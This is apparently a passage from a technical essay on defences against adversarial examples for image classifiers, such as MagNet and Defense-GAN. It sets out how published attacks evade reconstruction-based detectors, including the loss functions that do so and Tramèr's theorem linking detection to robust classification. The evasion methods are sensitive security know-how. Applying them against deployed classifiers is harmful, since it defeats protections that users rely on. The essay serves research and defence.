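As an invented example, suppose 2% of ordinary photographs have colours as unusual as those of a typical colour-shifted image. A detector that judges by colour and rejects all such attacks would also reject that 2%, which is four times the false-positive rate that Meng and Chen allowed for their CIFAR-10 reconstruction detector. If one input in a thousand is an attack, the system would reject about 20 legitimate photographs for every attack it stops. It would also repeatedly reject photographs from the same users, such as a diver whose pictures all have a blue cast.

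Some attacks leave even less to detect, such as a hue shift that turns a red car blue while the road stays grey. A perfect model of natural images would correctly accept the result, because the mistake lies in the classifier. Training the classifier on colour-shifted images addresses that mistake directly, but it requires changing the classifier, which MagNet was designed to avoid.

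## Attacks designed to pass the detector

The colour search doesn't take any defence into account. Any of its images that get past MagNet do so because the autoencoders happen to copy broad areas of colour. Premise 4 is that attackers who know about the check cannot readily design images to pass it. Carlini and Wagner tested this in 2017 with small pixel changes, in the grey-box setting for which Meng and Chen had claimed security. Their attack got past MagNet almost every time.

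### Thirty-two substitute autoencoders

The defender in this test had 16 autoencoders and picked a reformer at random. The attacker had no access to those 16, so Carlini and Wagner trained 32 of their own and searched for images that would get past all of them together. For an original image $x$ and a target class $t$, they minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j \max\big(m_j(x'),\,-\kappa\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big)$$

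Here $m_j(x')$ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, computed after the $j$-th substitute reformer has reconstructed the image. It is negative when the target class has the highest logit. $D_j(x')$ is the $j$-th substitute detector's score, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold.

The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second is the usual Carlini–Wagner term, computed after reconstruction and summed over all the reformers. If the target class trails by 3 logits for one reformer, that reformer adds 3 to the sum. A reformer's contribution stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$ (here 1 logit), so fooling one reformer by a wide margin cannot make up for failing to fool another.

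The third term penalises detection by adding the amount by which the detector's score exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 10, a score of 12 adds 2, while a score of 9 or 3 adds nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by making an accepted image look more ordinary. A search over $c$ and $d$ balances the three terms.

The lead of 1 logit and the substitute detectors' threshold both leave a margin for differences between the attacker's autoencoders and the defender's. The substitutes' threshold is low enough to flag 1% of ordinary images, compared with 0.1% for the defender's, so an image that only just passes the substitutes can score somewhat worse on the real detectors and still get through.

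Carlini and Wagner gave each of the first 1,000 test images a random wrong class as its target, which is harder for the attacker than accepting any wrong class. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 size of the change to the image was 2.25 on MNIST, up from 1.64 without MagNet, and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, up from 0.30. Spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.45 is a typical change of about 2 out of 255 brightness levels per value, compared with about 1.4 without MagNet. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, the confidence or the thresholds, and expected that tuning them would make the changes smaller.

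Each of these accepted, misclassified images is also an exception to one of the earlier premises, either premise 2 if it lies close to the manifold or premise 3 if it lies far away, since its reconstruction error is low. The CIFAR-10 examples are very close to natural photographs in pixel distance, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they are on the manifold in any stricter sense, so other attackers search a generative model's latent space.

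### Why MagNet's own test gave the opposite result

In Meng and Chen's grey-box test, examples made for one autoencoder usually failed against the others. The test used no detectors, which can only have helped the attacker, so the examples must have failed because Meng and Chen made each one for a single autoencoder, at confidence 0.

At confidence 0, an adversarial image barely crosses the decision boundary of one combination of autoencoder and classifier. A different autoencoder shifts that boundary slightly, so the image may be back on the correct side. As a simple model, suppose that moving the image in a single direction can fool every autoencoder, but the distance required varies at random. Moving it just far enough to fool one autoencoder would then fool a second one half the time. Moving it just far enough to fool 32 would fail on a new one only if the new one required a greater distance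 than all the others, which has a 1 in 33 chance.

Examples made for a single autoencoder transferred less than a tenth of the time, probably because they exploited peculiarities of that autoencoder, which an attack on 32 at once cannot do. Meng and Chen had assumed that the attacker "cannot feasibly mislead all possible defense", but the attacker could do so without having any of the defender's autoencoders.

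The comparison is inexact because Carlini and Wagner do not say whether the defender trained its 16 autoencoders with MagNet's diversity penalty. But that penalty was mild and seems unlikely to account for a difference this large.

They also broke APE-GAN, a defence much like MagNet's reformer. Its purifier is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish purified images from real ones. With full knowledge of the purifier, the attack always succeeded, and the mean L2 change on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.43 to 0.72. The purifier moved the adversarial images in the wrong direction, leaving them about a third further from the originals than before.

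### Sparse changes that need no knowledge of MagNet

Lu and colleagues showed that an attacker need not know about MagNet at all. They used the *elastic-net attack*, or EAD, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner attack:

$$c \cdot f(x') + \|x'-x\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the Carlini–Wagner classification term, and setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original attack. They made untargeted examples for the undefended classifier and then tested them on their own copy of MagNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack had evaded this copy at most 10% of the time on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the highest success rates for EAD.

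| Version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| With two divergence detectors added | 55.6% | Already included |
| With 256 filters per layer | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| With both changes | 66.3% | Not applicable |

Adding filters to MagNet's autoencoders had strengthened it against the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it raised EAD's best success rate on both datasets. A larger autoencoder copies its input more faithfully, perhaps including the attacker's changes. Lu and colleagues also trained autoencoders to minimise the L1 error instead of the squared error, in case the training loss explained the weakness, but EAD still evaded them.

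Their explanation starts with how EAD updates an image. After each gradient step, the attack restores any value that differs from the original by no more than $\beta$ and reduces all larger changes by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a change of 0.06 disappears and a change of 0.25 becomes 0.15. Over many steps, this leaves only the changes that matter most to the classifier, and they argue that such changes transfer better.

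Sparse changes may also be harder for MagNet to detect. Suppose the autoencoder ignores the attacker's change $\delta$ completely and returns the same output as for the original. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x+\delta-ae(x+\delta)\|_1 \le \|x-ae(x)\|_1 + \|\delta\|_1$$

so the L1 reconstruction error rises by no more than the L1 size of the change. Adding 0.01 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image and adding 0.55 to a single value have about the same L2 size. But the first can raise the L1 error by up to 31, and the second by at most 0.55. This can't be the whole explanation, because MagNet's MNIST version also has an L2 detector. The reformer may play a part as well, since its training on CIFAR-10 taught it to remove faint noise from the whole image rather than a few strong changes.

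The reported sizes of the changes are only partly useful for checking this. On CIFAR-10, the most successful EAD examples had a smaller mean L1 size than the Carlini–Wagner ones (2.88 against 3.68) but a larger L2 size (0.81 against 0.13), as expected of sparse changes. On MNIST, several of the reported L1 sizes are smaller than the corresponding L2 sizes, which is mathematically impossible.

Each success rate is also the best result from a range of confidence settings, and an oblivious attacker would not know which setting to choose. But a confidence of 15 gave the best result in most cases on both datasets, so the attacker would probably need only a few guesses.

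A defence that stops oblivious attackers may still be of little use. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini argue that any serious attacker would consider that there might be a defence and try to get around it. They broke two defences, including HGD, the denoiser that seemed to do well against colour-shifted images. When they ran ordinary projected gradient descent through the denoiser and classifier together, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%.

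### Ten earlier detectors

Before evading MagNet, Carlini and Wagner had studied ten other detection methods and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an oblivious attacker. The table gives the mean L2 size of the changes needed to fool the classifier alone, and to fool both the classifier and each of five detectors, for an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors.

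| How the detector works | Dataset | Classifier alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier has an extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| A second network examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| A second network examines the classifier's inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Compares inner-layer values with those of training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
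| Randomly switches off neurons and checks whether the answer varies | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The last method, dropout randomisation, held up best. On CIFAR-10 it raised the required change about fivefold, to 1.1, though Carlini and Wagner considered even that imperceptible. Their tests of it also show how easily an evaluation can overstate a defence. Their first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then rewrote the loss so that the image had to fool many randomised copies of the network at once, and 98% of the examples evaded detection. The accuracy of the diffusion purifiers similarly fell as researchers computed better gradients.

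Several of the ten methods bear directly on the manifold argument. One checked for unusual values in an image's last principal components, where natural images hardly vary. It worked on MNIST only because the borders of MNIST images are almost always black and the attack had slightly lightened some border pixels. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in these components. An autoencoder trained on MNIST also learns that borders are black, which may have contributed to MagNet's high scores on that dataset.

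Another method projected each image onto the leading principal components and back before classification, much as a linear autoencoder would in MagNet's reformer. A convolutional classifier trained on the projected images was still 99% accurate with as few as 25 of the 784 components, but it was no harder to attack than an ordinary convolutional network. The projection removed most of the directions in which a perturbation could affect the classifier, but attacks still succeeded using the remaining ones.

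The method that compares inner-layer values failed on CIFAR-10 for a different reason. It estimates how typical an image is of the class the classifier assigns it. In 80% of cases, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original photograph, because an image with unusual pixels can still have features that are highly typical of the wrong class.

### What a reliable detector would imply

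Researchers often assumed that detecting adversarial examples would be easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the gap between the two tasks is limited. Call a detector robust on an image $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and if it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that has no option to reject but is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, the classifier

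1. runs the detector on $\hat{x}$ and, if it accepts the image, returns its label,
2. otherwise searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image $x'$ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of $x'$.

If the attacker has moved the image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search must find something, because the original $x$ is within range and the detector accepts it. Whatever $x'$ it finds satisfies

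$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted $x'$, so the label is correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$, and this makes it robust up to $\varepsilon$. (The proof covers "an arbitrary metric" but uses a point halfway between two images. The usual norms guarantee such a point, but some metrics do not.)

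The construction requires searching for a nearby image that the detector accepts. This is generally intractable for a neural network, so the theorem does not provide a practical classifier. It also doesn't show that robust detection is impossible. Tramèr uses it to judge whether published claims are plausible. Of 14 detectors, 12 had reported results that would imply classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the reported accuracy was 75% against L2 changes of up to 2.9. That would imply a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

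The same calculation works for MagNet. It failed on 0.1% of adversarial images from the iterative attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.025, and it misclassified 13.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. If no other attack within that limit did better, MagNet would be robust on at least 86.7% of images at 0.025, or about 6.4 brightness levels. That would imply a classifier with 86.7% robust accuracy at half that distance, 3.2 levels. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison, four years later, had 85% at 2 levels and 79% at 4. Meng and Chen never claimed such robustness, but the comparison shows that the results in their table were far from the worst case.

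This use of the theorem assumes that classifiers would not become much more robust with unlimited computing time per image. Tramèr says that nobody knows whether this is true, but offers some evidence for it. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so a lack of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robustness. Results for defences with mathematical guarantees are also consistent with the assumption, as the best guaranteed classifier had 39% accuracy at 4 levels and the best guaranteed detector had 37% at 8.

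The theorem is also about whether bad images exist within a given distance, not whether an attacker can find them, which is the subject of premise 4. A defence could fail Tramèr's test and still frustrate attackers who don't know its parameters, but the grey-box attack shows that MagNet does not.

The construction would be practical for hue shifts, because the search covers a single number. Suppose a detector accepted and correctly labelled an ordinary photograph, and either rejected or correctly labelled every hue-shifted version of it. Given any of those versions, a program could step through 360 hues and return the first label the detector gave. One of those hues would be very close to the original, so the search would almost certainly find a label, and any label it found would be correct. A detector that caught every harmful hue shift could therefore also be used to classify hue-shifted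 photographs. The VGG16 network trained on colour-shifted images classified only 69.1% of images correctly under attack, although that attack also changed saturation.

### Raising the error instead of lowering it

Reconstruction error has since been used to detect AI-generated images. *Latent diffusion models* such as Stable Diffusion generate a compressed code, which an autoencoder's decoder turns into a picture. The same autoencoder usually reproduces that picture more accurately than it does a real photograph, so detectors can treat a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is fake. An attacker has to raise the error to pass a fake off as real, whereas evading MagNet requires keeping it low.

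*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) tests two attacks on these detectors. The pixel attack directly increases the difference between an image and its reconstruction, using LPIPS, a neural measure of visual difference that the detectors also rely on. The latent attack moves the image's internal code as far as possible from its starting point. Both take 20 gradient steps within an L-infinity limit.

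One study tested three detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD, on 300 generated images and 100 real ones. It measured AUROC, the chance that a real image has a higher error score than a fake one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When the fakes were altered by 3 or 4 brightness levels, AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below. Below 0.5, a detector tends to score the altered fakes as more real than the real images.

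The attack does not involve any particular detector, so the same altered images worked against all three. Images made using one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used another, though usually less well. JPEG compression and blurring did not reliably help the detectors. Light compression helped a little, but stronger compression made detection worse again.

This is easier than getting past MagNet, because the attacker only has to raise the reconstruction error and does not also have to fool a classifier. Even random noise raises the error, although Demchenko and colleagues found that their attacks generally did more damage for the same visible change. The findings that apply to MagNet are that small changes can control reconstruction error and that their effect can transfer between separately trained autoencoders.

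The word "inherently" in the title may be too strong to apply to every related method. The full version of RDD also measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the image's code. In a test on 100 images, this second score detected the altered fakes better as the attack grew stronger, especially for the latent attack. Changes that push an image off the manifold can therefore help it evade one check while making it easier to detect with another. But the attacks did not target the second score, so the test is weak evidence of how well that score would work against attacks that did.

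### Detectors tested against adaptive attacks in 2026

Detectors published in 2026 do better under adaptive testing, though those that work on single images still miss many attacks. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the *verifier*, to check its predictions. They train the verifier to give the original label for adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's prediction. It wrongly rejects about 5% of ordinary images.

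The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted when the attack targeted it directly, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. SVHN is the dataset of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 57.2 | 56.9 | 51.3 |
| Four older kinds of detector | 98.0–100 | 97.0–98.6 | 99.7–100 |

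The improvement comes from training against adaptive attacks. In one CIFAR-10 test, the verifier accepted 99.8% of the examples without this training and 53.8% with it. The training used only L-infinity attacks, and the protection did not extend far beyond them. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, the verifier accepted 95.6% of examples on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN. The defender again has to choose in advance which changes to prepare for, which Meng and Chen had hoped to avoid.

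*GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, also tested a detector based on how a classifier's inner layers relate to one another. Under four attacks that targeted both the classifier and the detector, the detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.877, but at its fixed threshold it was right about only 70.8% of images. The attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, whereas Carlini and Wagner had searched for the best balance against MagNet. A better-tuned attack might therefore lower these figures.

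Another approach is to test many images at once. In their study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner tried a standard statistical test for whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. It could not tell adversarial images from natural ones on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 of each. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how widely the classifier's inner features spread out and how they respond to added noise. To control the rate of false alarms, it sets the threshold by repeatedly shuffling the incoming images with known clean ones and measuring how large a difference arises by chance.

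This test almost always detected the attack in batches of only ten images, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels. Zhou and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack designed to evade it. The comparison with the 2017 results is not quite fair, because the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works and so leaves less to detect.

The test flags a batch without identifying the adversarial images in it. It can also flag harmless changes, such as a run of photographs taken in unusual conditions. Zhou and colleagues tested batches in which as few as 20% of the images were adversarial. An attacker who needs only one misclassification could hide a single image among fifty ordinary ones, reducing the share to about 2%.

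## Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Carlini and Wagner beat MagNet by exploiting imperfect autoencoders, so their attack doesn't show whether MagNet's approach would work with ideal ones. That depends mostly on premise 2, that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. If some lie on it, even a detector with an exact model of the manifold would accept them.

### A perfect detector

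Suppose a defender has a detector that accepts an image exactly when it lies on the manifold $M$, here meaning the images that the task can really produce. The defender also has a perfect reformer, which returns the nearest point of $M$. An image already on $M$ passes the detector, and the reformer returns it unchanged. MagNet's comparison of the classifier's answers before and after reconstruction then finds no difference at all. To beat this defence, the attacker needs an image $x'$ of true class $y$ with

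$$x' \in M \quad \text{and} \quad C(x') \neq y$$

where $C$ is the classifier's answer. Every mistake the classifier makes on a natural image meets both conditions. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Meng and Chen set out to protect gets 9.4% of ordinary images wrong, and the perfect defence would leave every one of those mistakes in place.

Rejecting the natural images that the classifier gets wrong would require the defender to know when the classifier is mistaken, which is close to knowing the right answer. Tramèr's theorem similarly connects robust detection to robust classification.

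To make a system misread a particular image, though, an attacker needs a misclassified input close to that image. In high dimensions, such an input can exist even when the classifier makes very few errors overall.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with a known manifold. The data are points in 500-dimensional space, split equally between two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. A detector can identify off-manifold points perfectly just by measuring their distance from the centre. But the data are spread evenly over each sphere, so all points on a sphere are equally probable and a likelihood test cannot single out the adversarial ones.

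They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, then tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere. It made no errors. They then searched for errors on the spheres themselves. Starting from a random data point, the attack

1. takes a small gradient step that raises the classifier's loss,
2. rescales the point to its original distance from the centre,
3. repeats until the network gives the wrong answer.

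The second step keeps the point on its own sphere, so its true class cannot change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so close and yet so rare. With suitably rotated axes $z_1, \dots, z_{500}$, it assigns a point to the inner sphere if

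$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

where training sets the numbers $\alpha_i$. The network is perfect only if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, it too made no errors on 20 million test points, although at least 325 of the 500 values were outside that range.

The wrong $\alpha_i$ values cancel out on typical points. A random point on the inner sphere has $z_i^2$ of roughly 1/500 for each axis, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$. If that average is 0.8, the sum is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and the network classifies both points correctly. But if one $\alpha_i$ is 1.2, the network misclassifies the point where that axis meets the inner sphere, because the sum there is 1.2. Random sampling practically never produces a point so close to one axis, but an attacker can move towards it.

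Errors on the manifold are avoidable, even on this task. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the simpler network on an unlimited supply of new points, all 500 values ended up in the correct range.

### How far away the nearest error can be

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier for this task, whatever its design. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and $d$ the mean distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, approximately,

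$$d \le \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1 - \mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1%, it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, the mean distance to an error is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 0.10$$

The proof starts from the known result that, among all error regions of a given size on a sphere, a cap is the furthest from the other points on average. A cap is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut, such as all points whose first coordinate exceeds some height. The 500 squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. A cap holding 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above zero, at a height of about 0.10. Most points have a first coordinate near zero,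 so they are only about 0.10 from the cap.

Reducing the error rate helps very little. At one error in a million, the limit is about 0.21, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten thousand only doubles the distance. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their errors were nearly as far away as the limit allows, so rearranging the same number of errors would not have helped much.

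### Why images may be different

High dimension is one of two features of the spheres that make errors unusually easy to reach. Each sphere is a 499-dimensional surface, whereas the estimates for CIFAR-10 suggest a few dozen dimensions, though possibly many more. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the first experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the trained networks improved until the attack no longer found errors.

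The other is that a sphere varies equally in every direction. Images vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier could in principle confine its errors to the far end of a direction in which images vary a lot. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing such an error region from the leading principal component. The table compares this region with two real networks and with a region built from a direction in which digits hardly vary.

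| Error region on MNIST | Share of digits in it | Mean L2 distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed, along the leading component | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.0 |
| Constructed, along a low-variance component | 0.01% | 0.084 |

The ordinary network has fewer errors than the first constructed region, but they are only a fifth as far away. A theorem based on the error rate alone therefore could not explain why adversarial examples are so close to MNIST digits. The adversarially trained network has twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but they are almost four times as far away. Its true distance is probably somewhat below 5.0, because attacks do not always find the nearest error.

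These distances are to the nearest misclassified point in pixel space, which need not be a digit. Errors on the manifold could be further away. The spheres example shows that an accurate classifier can have errors on the manifold near almost every data point, but we need tests on images to find out whether image classifiers have them too.

### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made that check in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. Six numbers control these transformations, so the possible images of a given letter in a given typeface form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional pixel space. They also used two datasets whose manifolds are unknown, EMNIST (handwritten characters) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of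 clothing).

They call a perturbed version $\tilde{x}$ of an image with label $y$ an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{but} \quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \text{ for every other class } y'$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $p$ comes from the true data distribution. The second condition excludes changes that alter what the image shows. Moving along the manifold can gradually bend a 5 into a 6, and a classifier that then answers "6" has made no mistake. For a colour-shifted frog, the condition on the label is easy to accept, and the doubtful part is whether the distribution produces such an image at all.

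Stutz and colleagues first attacked the classifiers with ordinary projected gradient descent and measured how far each adversarial image was from the manifold. On FONTS, they searched over the six numbers for the image of the same letter and typeface closest to the adversarial image. This was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about equal to the size of the attacker's change. The attack had therefore left the manifold almost at right angles. On EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by the flat space through the test image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

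They offer a theoretical reason. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero everywhere on the manifold around $x$. If the loss does not change along the manifold, its gradient has no component in any direction $v$ along it:

$$\langle \nabla L(x), v \rangle = 0$$

The gradient then points straight off the manifold, and so does an attack that follows it.

The measurements support premise 2 for ordinary attacks by showing that they do not stay on the manifold by accident. The right angle is less informative than it sounds, though, because a random change would also leave the manifold almost at right angles. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has, on average, only 6/784 of its squared length within a given six-dimensional subspace, so about 99.6% of its length points away from a six-dimensional manifold. For the 50-dimensional approximation on EMNIST, the figure is about 97%.

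The finding also does not give a defender a detector. Stutz and colleagues measured the distances using both the original image and the altered one, and they point out that a defender has only the altered one.

### Searching along the manifold

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed what the attacker controls. The attacker encodes the image $x$ as a short code $z$ and looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the code that makes the classifier fail on the decoded image:

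$$\max_{\zeta} \; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le 0.3$$

The attacker changes only the code, so the result is always an output of the decoder. On FONTS, the decoder can be the program that drew the letters, so every result is a genuine member of the dataset. For the other datasets, each class has its own autoencoder, with a code of ten numbers. An autoencoder trained only on 5s should produce only 5s, so the true label should stay the same.

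The attack worked, although on-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On FONTS, the changes shift and rotate the letter. On EMNIST, one change removes the tail of an 8, and on Fashion-MNIST, one removes the collar of a pullover. None of these changes looks like noise. Premise 2 is therefore false on FONTS as a general claim about adversarial examples, because a perfect detector would accept misclassified images that lie near a given test image.

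The results for learned manifolds are weaker evidence. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that some decoded images, such as an irregular letter A, are not strictly part of the true manifold. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, most examples did not look very realistic.

They then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. As the test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, especially clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. Unless the classifiers had adversarial training, extra data made hardly any difference to how often ordinary attacks succeeded. More data therefore helps mainly against the examples that a perfect manifold detector would miss, rather than those it would catch.

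Training with on-manifold adversarial examples also made the classifiers more accurate, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was largest on FONTS with the exact decoder, still significant on EMNIST, and small on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned decoders were less accurate.

### Are these just test errors?

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold is "essentially generalization". An image on the manifold is one that the task could produce, so a classifier that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake. Someone defending MagNet could go further and argue that a detector isn't meant to fix such mistakes, and that Meng and Chen's definition of adversarial examples already excludes naturally occurring images.

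This is a reasonable way to divide the credit between a classifier and its defence, but it does not help a person who relies on the whole system and wants the right label. It also makes premise 2 true by definition.

The reply also uses the error rate to measure the danger, but the spheres show that it can be a poor measure. The error rate on a test set is how often a randomly chosen point is an error, whereas an attacker cares how often a chosen point has an error nearby. On the spheres, none of 20 million random points was an error, yet the attack found an error close to the typical starting point. The two quantities may rise and fall together, as they did on FONTS, and still differ enormously.

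The reply is right that the remedy is a better classifier, since no detector can fix these mistakes without rejecting natural images. Gilmer and colleagues draw the same conclusion for the spheres, where most errors are adversarial relative to some nearby data point and nothing distinguishes them from other points on the sphere. They warn that the relationship is more complicated for real images.

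### The true manifold and a generator's range

Nobody has the true manifold outside artificial datasets, so attackers and defenders use a generative model instead. The *range* of a generator $G$ is the set of all images it can output. An attacker who searches over the codes of $G$ always stays in its range, but the resulting images may not lie on the manifold of natural images. The table gives some typical cases.

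| Image | On the true manifold? | In the generator's range? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with detail that the generator cannot reproduce | Yes | No |
| Convincing generated digit | Probably | Yes |
| Shape halfway between a 2 and an 8 | No | Often |
| Generated face with visible flaws | No | Yes |
| Photograph altered by an ordinary pixel attack | No | Usually not |

An adversarial example must be on the true manifold to refute premise 2, but to defeat a defence built on a particular generator, it only has to be in that generator's range, or close enough for the defence to treat it as a member. Images in or near the generator's range defeated the next defence.

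### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replaced MagNet's autoencoder with the generator of a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns a random code into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training improves the generator until its images are hard to distinguish from real ones. Given an input $x$, Defense-GAN

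1. starts from ten random codes,
2. adjusts each one by 200 steps of gradient descent to reduce $\|G(z) - x\|_2^2$,
3. gives the classifier the closest image it has found, $G(z^*)$, in place of $x$.

The remaining distance between $G(z^*)$ and $x$ can also serve as a detector, much like MagNet's reconstruction error.

Defense-GAN passes the classifier only images that its generator can produce, and a generator trained on digits produces mostly digits. Unlike MagNet, Defense-GAN has no network that could copy an unfamiliar input to the output.

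Samangouei and colleagues also expected Defense-GAN's search for a code to obstruct attackers, who would have to compute gradients back through its 200 steps. Under three white-box attacks on four MNIST classifiers, accuracy was between 91.6% and 98.9% with Defense-GAN and between 2.1% and 19.1% with MagNet. Meng and Chen had never claimed that MagNet was secure against white-box attacks.

They also found that, under attack, accuracy on MNIST first rose with the number of gradient steps the defence used to search for the closest image. It then fell, because a longer search also reproduced some of the attacker's changes.

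### From 96% to 55%

Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples inside the generator's range. For an MNIST digit $x$, they searched for a code $z$ whose image $G(z)$ was close to $x$ but was classified differently. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return each such image unchanged, because the closest image in the range to $G(z)$ is $G(z)$ itself, and the classifier would then get it wrong. They therefore describe the principle behind the defence as having 0% accuracy.

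The real Defense-GAN survived this attack because its search is imperfect. Given $G(z)$, the search is meant to recover $z$, but gradient descent tends to settle on a slightly different code, and the classifier often labels the resulting image correctly.

Athalye and colleagues then used the gradient shortcut that had worked on PixelDefend. This attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving accuracy at 55%. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the originally claimed accuracy as 96%.

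### From 55% to 3%

Jalal and colleagues returned to the generator's range and allowed for the defence's inaccuracy. Their attack looks for a code $z$ that solves

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[ L\Big(C\Big(G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big), y\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|G(z) - x\|_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

Here $\tau$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size, and $L$ is positive when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class $y$. The attack averages over 100 noise draws to find an image whose neighbours also fool the classifier. If Defense-GAN returns a nearby image instead of $G(z)$, the classifier is still likely to be wrong.

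The attack starts from the code whose image is closest to $x$, then raises the loss while a penalty keeps the image within the limit. It reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test digits to 3% when the defence used Athalye and colleagues' settings, including 20,000 gradient steps. With the original 200 steps, the defence's output varies more between runs, so the attacker also had to try several noise levels, and accuracy fell to 5%.

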